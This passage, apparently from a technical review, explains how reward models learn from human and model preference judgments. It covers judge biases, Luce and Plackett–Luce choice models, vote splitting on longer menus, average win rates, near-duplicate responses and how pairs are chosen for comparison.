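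Part of the problem is how engineers read the score. A judge model assigns a probability to every grade, but engineers often keep only the likeliest one. If a judge gives 60% to a seven and 40% to an eight, the average is 7.4, which can separate this response from one where the judge gives 100% to a seven. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that keeping only the likeliest grade from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters left 35% of RewardBench pairs tied. Using the average raised the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

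With averaged scores, the small Llama model did better judging responses one at a time than seeing both together, where its best result was 76.8%. GPT-4o did better by comparing, with 90.5% against 88.0%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to use two responses at once. Training can change this, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses pairs to improve small judges that only score single answers.

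### Position, language and chance

Model judges can also change their verdicts when the responses stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. One of the judges favoured the response in first position on 21 of the 29 tasks.

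Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Still, the judges regularly picked a winner between responses to which they gave almost the same score, so relying heavily on a single verdict is risky.

Language can also bias a comparison. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, so they leaned towards English regardless of content. The judges' preference for text they find predictable may explain part of this bias, but they still favoured English when both answers were equally predictable. Switching to scores wouldn't necessarily help, because earlier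 studies found that models also give lower scores to text in less widely used languages.

Position bias can also affect a judge that scores a single response against a rubric. A rubric usually lists its grades in order, so choosing one is like answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the grades so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, had the opposite bias, and its larger one showed almost none.

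Changing the order of the grades changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a judge scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also mattered. Averaging over a few random orders removed most of the error, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. For comparisons, the usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Both remedies need extra calls to the judge, and neither removes a preference for assertive or English text.

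### Choosing a format

Comparisons usually work better than ratings when people judge short items that are hard to score, such as images or clips of movement. They are less noisy and often faster, and evaluators don't have to agree on what each score means. For long answers, comparisons may not save time. Evaluators who have to read two answers anyway can rate both side by side and then pick the better one, which provides two ratings and a comparison for little extra effort.

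Ratings are preferable when there are many items and little time to judge them, or when each response has to meet a definite standard. A model that checks whether an answer follows instructions should score each answer separately, because comparing answers makes it more likely to reward tone. For subtle differences between good answers, a strong model may do better with comparisons, as long as it judges each pair in both orders and can declare a tie. Results for small models conflict too much to support a general rule.

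Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a format. Engineers should also measure the time per label, because a format with half the noise may not be worth using if each label takes fifteen times as long.

Researchers can also use comparisons to set the order and a few ratings to set the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose up to six reference paintings per group whose ratings the experts nearly agreed on. They held these fixed when they ranked the paintings from comparisons, then converted the scores into grades with the same kind of logistic formula that can calibrate a reward model. Two ranking methods then gave grades that differed by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 without the reference paintings. The scale reflects what these experts meant by a 2, 3 or 4, so another panel could order the paintings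 the same way but grade them differently.

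## Menus of three or more options

Evaluators often see more than two options at once, as they did for InstructGPT. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) mentions tools that suggest several replies to a support agent and use the agent's choice as training data. A longer menu can provide more information per question, but the usual formula for long menus can give the lower score to the type of response that most people prefer.

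### From a pair to a list

In 1959, Luce extended the Bradley–Terry formula to a menu S of any size, so that an option's chance is its share of the whole menu's strength:

P(A chosen from S) = exp(r_A) / Σ exp(r_j)

where the sum runs over every option j on the menu. The formula also follows from Thurstone's noisy impressions with Gumbel noise, by the same integral as for two options. Economists call it the logit model.

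The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The evaluator picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K options in the order 1, 2, …, K, the probability is

P(1 > 2 > … > K) = [exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K))] × [exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K))] × …

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. A comes first with probability 6/10, and B then beats C with probability 3/4, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 45%. The other two orders that put A above B are A, C, B (15%) and C, A, B (6.7%). The three probabilities add up to 66.7%, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B when only those two are compared.

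### What a longer list adds

The information in an answer depends on how many answers were possible. In bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the most that one answer can provide is:

| Options on the menu | Picking the best | Ranking them all | Pairs in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 18.5 | 36 |

A ranking of nine options gives 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking has to put A above C.

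*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to learn from rankings of K options. Engineers can fit the Plackett–Luce formula to each complete ranking, or split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to those, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, both methods converge on the true scores, but given enough data, fitting complete rankings gives a smaller error than fitting pairs from the same rankings. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, the difference was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

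This result compares two uses of the same rankings, and doesn't show that longer rankings are better. In fact, Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the full-list method gets worse as the list grows, which they put down to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, gave what they believe is the first guarantee that improves with length. After T rankings of K responses, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as

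1 / √(K × T)

Under this bound, learning from rankings of eight responses takes about a quarter as many rounds as learning from pairs. The bound assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the algorithm chooses its own menus, favouring responses whose relative scores are still uncertain. In tests on two question-and-answer datasets, policies improved as the menus grew from two to seven responses, although the rankings came from an existing reward model rather than from people.

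In Lee and colleagues' simulations, splitting rankings into pairs worked slightly better than using the full-list formula, because it let their algorithm choose menus without approximation. However, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a proof that the full-list formula (Plackett–Luce) is less sensitive than the pairwise one (Bradley–Terry) to small changes in the data when preferences are nearly certain.

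Ranking every option takes more effort than picking the best one, but it can teach as much from a shorter menu. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that, in a driving simulation and a lunar-lander game, ranking three options taught a reward as well as picking the best of five. People can hold only so many options in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to stop at seven. Evaluators could also rank only their top few options, but *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) describes it as an open question how much harder learning becomes as evaluators go from ranking every option to picking only the best.

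### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two menus S and T that both contain A and B,

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T)

The formula implies this because both chances have the same denominator. It cancels, and the ratio is exp(r_A − r_B) on every menu.

If every option has some chance of being picked, IIA also implies Luce's formula, so the two assumptions are equivalent. To see why, let each option's strength be its chance of being picked from the menu of all options. IIA then requires any two options' chances to have the same ratio on every smaller menu that contains both. Since the chances on a menu add up to one, each option's chance must equal its share of the menu's total strength.

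Voting theory also has a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns a group's decision rather than the odds of a choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests the voting version in a simulation. RLHF produced the option that the majority preferred out of two, but switched to the other one when a third option was added.

Xu and colleagues show the problem with Luce's assumption using three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". In their example, half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. When the menu is just "dog" and "cat", each gets 50% of the choices, so they have equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should have that score too. Luce's formula then predicts that each of the three words gets a third of the choices. But dog lovers would still pick "dog", and cat lovers would split their 50%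 between "cat" and "feline". The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection in 1960, and the standard version is about commuters who choose between a red bus and a blue one.

In this example, the odds of "dog" against "cat" move from 1:1 to 2:1 only because cat lovers now have two ways to express the same preference. No individual has changed their mind. This differs from the case where a person prefers A to B until C appears, and then prefers B.

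Choice shares can sometimes show whether adding an option to a menu changed people's preferences. If each person's ranking stays the same, the new option can reduce an existing option's share but can't increase it. So if an existing option's share rises when the menu grows, and the people choosing from the two menus are otherwise alike, the larger menu must have changed some people's preferences. If the share falls, preferences may or may not have changed.

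### How the majority's choice gets the lower score

Suppose 60% of evaluators like type-1 responses, 40% like type-2 responses, and nobody cares which response of their preferred type they get. Xu and colleagues consider a menu with two type-1 responses and one type-2 response. The majority splits its votes, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To reproduce them, the reward model must give the type-2 response a score that is higher by

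ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) = 0.29

On a menu with one response of each type, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the type-1 response scores higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. Adding a second copy of the type-1 response reverses the order. More data won't correct this, because the scores already match the shares on the larger menu exactly.

Xu and colleagues also work out when this happens on menus of K responses from a model that produces type 1 with probability q. Type 1 gets the lower score if the share of evaluators who like it is below

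(q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K)

This is type 1's average share of the places on menus that contain both types. If the two types had equal scores, type 1 would win that share of the time under Luce's formula. If it wins less often, its score must be lower than the other type's.

For pairs, the threshold is always 50%, so the majority's favourite gets the higher score. If the model produces type 1 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% for menus of three and 66% for menus of four, and it approaches 80% as menus grow. The problem is therefore worse when the starting model already gives most people what they want, because the menu fills with similar good answers. In simulations where 60% of people preferred type 1, models trained with either RLHF or DPO learned to produce type-1 responses when trained on pairs and type-2 responses when trained on larger menus.

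Some other training methods can fail even with pairs, because they use the policy's own probabilities as the strengths in Luce's formula. A 60–40 preference for type 1 over type 2 then makes each type-1 response 1.5 times as likely as each type-2 response. With 10 possible type-1 responses and 100 of type 2, the total weights are 15 and 100, so the policy produces a type-1 response only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

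### One prompt and simulated evaluators

Xu and colleagues tested the problem in a real reward model using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers built 800 training menus with one answer from each model, and another 800 with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also simulated the evaluators. In 30% of cases, the researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the other 70%, as someone who wanted to learn more. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time on both kinds of menu. The researchers then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the reward model and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

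The reward model trained on pairs predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time, the best it could do when 30% of the choices went the other way. The model trained on menus of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The menus of four barely met the condition for failure. GPT-4's answers filled 75% of the places and won 70% of the time, so each got about 23% of the choices, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. With two GPT-4 answers instead of three and the same 70% win rate, each would have got 35%, and the scores should have been in the right order.

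The experiment's one prompt is enough to show that the error occurs in a neural network trained on varied text, as well as in the equations. The researchers say that other prompts gave similar results, but they present only this one, so the experiment can't show how often the error occurs in ordinary data.

Simulated evaluators can't show how people divide their votes either. The instructions created two groups with opposite tastes, but real evaluators may care about accuracy or tone and clearly prefer one of three informative answers. Language models' choices also have their own quirks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios and found that they satisfied IIA least well of six standard conditions for rational choice. Separate evidence that people's choices often violate IIA comes from a study of many datasets, cited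 in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025).

### Turning lists into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each answer into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may also have flaws. Whether it works depends on what the evaluators were asked. If they only picked a winner, engineers can record that the winner beat each of the other options. On the menu with two type-1 responses, each type-2 win then counts as two victories over type 1, while each type-1 win counts as one victory over type 2. For every 100 evaluators, type 2's 40 wins become 80 victories and type 1's 60 wins become 60, so the error is still ln(4/3).

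Full rankings solve this problem. People who like type 1 put both type-1 responses above the type-2 response, and people who like type 2 put it above both. That makes 120 victories for type 1 and 80 for type 2, which gives the correct gap of ln(3/2). Fitting the Plackett–Luce formula to the same rankings also gives the right order, but exaggerates the gap:

| What evaluators saw and did | How engineers fit the scores | Type 1's lead over type 2 |
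|---|---|---|
| Chose from one response of each type | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Picked the best of three | Luce's formula | −0.29 |
| Picked the best of three | Winner beats each loser | −0.29 |
| Ranked all three | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Ranked all three | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |

The full-list formula is more efficient when people's rankings follow it, but splitting the rankings into pairs is safer when groups of people want different things. If the way people order two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, the pairs in their rankings match the choices they would have made between those two options alone. However, every evaluator has to rank all the options, including ones that nobody would choose.

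### Grouping similar options

Another remedy is to keep the winner-only data and change the formula. The nested logit model, which economists use to study travel, puts similar options into groups. A person first chooses a group, then an option within it. The chance of choosing a group is its share of the total weight, where

weight of a group = (Σ exp(r_j / λ))^λ

and the sum runs over the group's options. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how different they are. At λ = 1 the model is the same as Luce's. As λ approaches 0, two identical options count as one.

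If "cat" and "feline" form one group, "dog" stands alone, and all three words score zero, the group has weight 2^λ and "dog" has weight 1. "Dog" then gets 33% of the choices at λ = 1, 41% at λ = 0.5, and nearly 50% when λ is close to 0.

Someone still has to define the groups. Transport comes in a few kinds, but chatbot answers are harder to group because two of them can share a conclusion and differ in length, tone and evidence. Engineers could group answers by their similarity in a language model's internal representation, but those groups may not match what evaluators care about. Engineers also need menus with different mixes of options to estimate λ, because on a single menu a change in the scores can have the same effect as a change in λ.

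### Modelling people with different tastes

The mixed logit model groups people instead of options. Each group g has its own scores, and the overall chance is an average:

P(A from S) = Σ (share of group g) × exp(r_gA) / Σ exp(r_gj)

The outer sum runs over groups and the inner sum over the menu. Suppose dog lovers give "dog" a score of 5 and the other words 0, while cat lovers give "dog" 0 and the other words 5. "Dog" is then chosen 50% of the time against "cat" alone and 49.5% of the time when "feline" is added. The population's choices therefore violate IIA even though each person's choices satisfy it.

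Learning such a model from pairs can be impossible. In the pet example, every pair of words splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent between all three. Luce's formula goes wrong on a menu of all three words, but that menu does distinguish the two cases. "Dog" gets half the choices in the pet example and would get a third if everyone were indifferent.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a general version of this argument for scores that are weighted sums of known features. If half the population has one set of weights and half has the opposite set, people split evenly on every pair of options. One binary choice per person therefore can't identify the mix of tastes, however many people take part, but one choice among three can if the options are varied enough.

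Several answers from the same person help too, because someone who picks "dog" over "cat" will probably pick it over "feline". Chidambaram and colleagues developed a version of DPO that uses such patterns. It estimates how likely each evaluator is to belong to each group, trains a policy for each group on answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Engineers who use it have to record who gave each answer and train several policies. *MoPLEx* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings. Its accuracy in predicting preferences within groups was about 15% higher, in relative terms, than that of mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. But training a mixture of full Plackett–Luce models exceeded a 48-gigabyte memory limit when lists had more than 20 responses.

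Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of Thurstone's model in which a person who likes one option is more likely to like certain others. These correlations can't be determined from choices between pairs, but they can be from choices of the best of three. The researchers tested the model by giving it a person's ranking of four items and having it predict that person's choice between two more. On artificial data where tastes were strongly correlated but all items were equally popular, the model was right 79% of the time when trained on menus of three and 50% when trained on pairs.

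The gains over Luce's formula were small on real data about sushi, jokes and films. Accuracy rose most, from 66% to 68%, on a sushi survey in which everyone ranked every item. Most of the other datasets showed no difference, probably because general popularity already explained most of the choices.

The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose what to offer. Under the model based on Luce's formula, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. Under the model with correlations, it was tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion, but the people who like it tend to be less keen on tuna, so more people found their favourite on the menu.

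## Which options are compared, and how often

Showing evaluators only two options at a time prevents the vote splitting that can happen with a longer list. But the choice of which pairs to show, and how often, can still change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three rates, and the best-fitting scores depend on how often evaluators compare A with C:

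| Comparisons of A with C | Predicted: A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many as for each other pair | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| As many as for each other pair | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Ten times as many | 64% | 64% | 76% |

### The closest fit to the pairs people saw

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general rule behind this table. It uses the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair comes before evaluators, whichever option wins. Suppose a share p of evaluators prefer A to B, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts q. The average training loss on that pair is

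−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

= [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket depends only on how much evaluators disagree, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted win rates, which is zero only when q equals p. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual preferences, with each pair weighted by how often evaluators compared it.

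If some set of scores reproduces every win rate, it makes every divergence zero, so the mix of pairs doesn't matter with unlimited data. Otherwise, the mix determines which errors remain after fitting. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to those best-fitting scores as with the original preferences. But the predicted win rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 with the original preferences.

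A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure quality, either. Engineers sometimes create pairs without asking anyone, by taking the "chosen" response from a strong model and the "rejected" one from a weak model. If they draw the two independently for each prompt, Bradley–Terry scores fit the data exactly, and a response's score is

r = log(how often it appears as chosen / how often it appears as rejected)

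A response that the strong model writes 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time gets a score of ln 3, even if it is wrong.

### Margins and connections

With limited data, the choice of pairs also affects how quickly a reward model learns the right order. Pukdee and colleagues find that the speed depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them.

A pair's margin is the true gap between the two options' scores. If the margin is 2, the estimated gap can be almost 2 too small without reversing the order, but if the margin is 0.1, a small error can reverse it.

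The choice of pairs matters because errors add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose evaluators make 900 comparisons among ten responses of nearly equal quality. If they arrange the responses in a row and compare only neighbours, 100 times each, the standard error of the estimated quality gap is 0.2 between neighbours but 0.6 between the two ends. If they spread the 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs, the standard error is 0.2 for every pair.

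A reward model also connects responses through its shared parameters, so the researchers use a broader measure. They take two scoring functions that the network could learn and divide how much the functions differ on the compared pairs by how much they differ on the responses used for testing. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two functions. If it is near zero, two functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree widely on the test. For any gap k, the resulting guarantee has the form

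accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

where D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with more data.

In simulations with 16 responses, accuracy was poor when the rejected responses were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. A dataset that compares good answers only with very bad ones gives little information about which good answer is best. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large enough.

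The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But four datasets are weak evidence, and the two safety datasets ranked in the opposite order to the one their connectivity would predict. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test prompts were similar to its own.

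### Average win rates

The mix of pairs matters most when evaluators want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made it. They prove that if evaluators compare all pairs equally often, and each option can have its own score, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

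The key step is that, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this step to Zermelo. If R has a higher score than B, the model predicts that R does better than B against every other option and wins more than half of its direct comparisons with B. R's predicted average is therefore higher than B's, so its actual average must be higher too.

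For example, suppose 55 evaluators rank three responses B, R, G, and another 45 rank them R, G, B. If everyone judges every pair, the win rates are:

| | Against B | Against R | Against G | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| R | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| G | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B beats each of the other options more than half the time, but R has the highest average win rate because it always beats G. R's best-fitting score is 0.53 higher than B's, which implies that R beats B 63% of the time, although it actually wins 45%. If engineers remove G from the data, B's score is higher than R's by ln(55/45), or 0.20.

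The reversal is separate from the failures of IIA on longer menus, because no one changed their mind about B and R or saw more than two responses at once.

Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for responses that engineers draw at random from a language model, where common responses count more in the average. If G makes up a share g of the draws, R's average win rate minus B's is

0.45g − 0.05(1 − g)

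so R leads only if the model writes G more than 10% of the time. How often the model writes a poor response can therefore determine which of two better ones gets the higher score.

Combining the votes before training can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that when a pair has several judgments, many developers keep only the majority's choice. In this example, doing so would make B win both of its pairs and come first, even with G in the data.

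### A fault or a reasonable compromise

There is a good argument that B should come first, since it would win a head-to-head vote against either R or G. Everyone thinks G is worse than R, so it is hard to see why including G should affect the choice between B and R. A maximal lottery, a voting rule that some training methods approximate, would pick B with or without G.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that average win rates also give evaluators a reason to lie. If 36 of B's 55 supporters falsely claimed to prefer G to R, R's average would fall to 54.5% and B would lead.

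The argument for R is that it is everyone's first or second choice, whereas 45 people put B last. R's supporters rank another response between R and B, but B's supporters put R directly after B, which may mean that the minority cares more about the choice. If each step down a ranking is equally bad, R is better on average. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority. They also report the standard objection that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

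Whether R is a reasonable compromise depends on what G is. If G is a different kind of answer that people might really want, then 45 people preferring even G to B is useful evidence against B. If G is just R with some grammatical mistakes, their preference is almost no evidence of how much they dislike B, and R benefits because G happened to be sampled. The Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases the same way.

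Average win rates can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. But they warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

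Hidden context can come from the question people are asked as well as from the people themselves. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, half the comparisons are about which response is more helpful, and half about which is less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on the helpfulness data in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

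Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide when judgments conflict, and to rank responses by a score near the bottom of the distribution. One version of this method ranked the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it used average scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

### What a mixed population's choices leave out

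A developer might want to avoid this dispute by giving each response its average reward across the population. If a single evaluator's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of that person's reward gaps can be calculated from win rates. But for a mixed population, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can always recover the average rewards without knowing who gave each answer, even with two evaluators, two options and unlimited comparisons.

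To see why, suppose A beats B 75% of the time overall. Both evaluators might pick A 75% of the time, which gives each a gap of 1.10. Or one might pick A 99.9% of the time and the other 50.1%, which gives gaps of 6.91 and 0.004 and an average of 3.46. The pooled data are the same in both cases. As the first evaluator's rate approaches 100% and the second's approaches 50%, the average gap grows without limit, while the overall rate stays at 75%.

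With three evaluators, even the order can be wrong. If two pick A 80% of the time and the third picks it 0.1% of the time, A wins 53% of comparisons. But the third person's reward gap of −6.9 outweighs the others' gaps of 1.4, so B has the higher average reward. If all three had picked A 53% of the time, A would have won just as often but would also have had the higher average reward. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, but it can help to have several answers known to come from the same person.

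### Near-duplicates

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, and each version can count as a separate option. Suppose the list contains nine versions of B, one R and one G, and people have no preference between the versions of B. If evaluators compare all pairs equally often, each version of B now has an average win rate of 51%, and R has 50.5%. The copies put B ahead because a much smaller share of R's comparisons are now against G.

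Procaccia and colleagues call near-duplicates "approximate clones". They want a method whose scores barely change when someone adds a response very similar to an existing one, and prove that the standard fit doesn't have this property. Their alternative gives each response a weight:

1. A language model turns every response into a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together.
2. Each response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response.
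3. In training, the loss on each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses.

For example, suppose responses sit at three corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. If a near-copy is added a tenth of the way along the top edge from that corner, the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The other responses' weights fall only slightly. The scores now follow a weighted average win rate, so if the nine versions of B shared the weight of one response, R would lead again.

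The researchers tried this on text by having GPT-4o-mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of evaluator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions that focused on romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies to the data, after which descriptions that focused on art scored highest. Under the weighted fit, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed.

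The experiment shows that the problem can occur with real text, even when each response appears in only one comparison. But the researchers designed it to show the problem, and they note that ordinary answers to this prompt may not fall into such distinct groups. The experiment therefore can't show how often near-duplicates distort real datasets.

The weighted fit also depends on how engineers measure similarity, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may count as similar, although the difference matters a great deal. The weights also give equal importance to every region of the space of possible answers, including regions where nobody would write an answer.

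A reward model can merge options by itself if its network represents them identically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that merging loses real differences in preference, because the model has to give merged options the same score, but that it can also remove cycles that no scores could fit. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest when the network kept an intermediate amount of detail.

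### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In a long list of responses, many pairs would be a waste of an evaluator's time because the winner is obvious. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next pair. A simple measure of how informative a pair might be is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that the first response wins. The measure is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the result is certain.

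Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, combined this measure with the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar results in each round. In simulations with 100 items, their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit estimated the items' values better than their method only after more than 17,500 comparisons. But their method requires evaluators to work in rounds, because engineers can't choose the next pairs until the previous answers arrive.

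The best rule for choosing which pair to compare can depend on how noisy the answers are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain result worked best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, choosing the pair that would most separate the items' estimated scores, relative to the remaining uncertainty, worked better. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses hardly affected the ranking.

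These simulations repeatedly compare items from a fixed list, each with a single true value. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, which can write new responses for every comparison. Several language models answer each prompt, a reward model estimates a range of plausible scores for each answer, and a replaceable selection rule picks two answers for annotation.

It is less clear that active selection helps once a policy is learning from its own responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. The active method picked prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times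 as long. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model's responses are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

Active selection did help in some unstable runs. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, training on randomly chosen pairs sometimes damaged its general abilities. Its average score on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With active selection, the scores hardly changed. The study covered only one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other methods or larger models might give different results.

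Adaptive selection also changes how often each pair is compared. In the B, R, G example, everyone prefers R to G, so a method that picks pairs with uncertain results would soon stop comparing them. If R and G are compared less than an eighth as often as each of the other pairs, B ranks first. The simulations with fixed lists couldn't reveal this problem because they gave every item a single true value.

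Mixing in random pairs would help. In one of Jayasinghe and colleagues' tests, the rule that chose the most uncertain pair covered 49% of the pairs. Choosing 20% of the comparisons at random raised coverage to 72% without making the ranking noticeably worse. Engineers could then give rarely chosen pairs more weight in the loss, so that the scores reflect the intended mix of pairs rather than the mix that was quickest to learn from.

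## How the menu changes what people value

The other options on a menu can change which of two options a person prefers, which psychologists call a context effect. In the examples of vote splitting and average win rates, by contrast, each person's preferences stayed the same. Context effects are a problem for a system that learns from choices, because someone who prefers A to B on one menu and B to A on another has no single order of preference for the system to learn.

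A menu can also keep affecting how people value an option after the menu has changed. When people learn from experience how good an option is, they partly learn how it compared with the other options available at the time. They then make predictable mistakes when the same option appears alongside different ones.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. X costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, and Y costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The shop then adds a third beer:

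| Effect | Added beer | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | X gains on Y |
| Compromise | $3.40, quality 90 | Y gains on X |
| Similarity | $1.85, quality 51 | Y gains on X |

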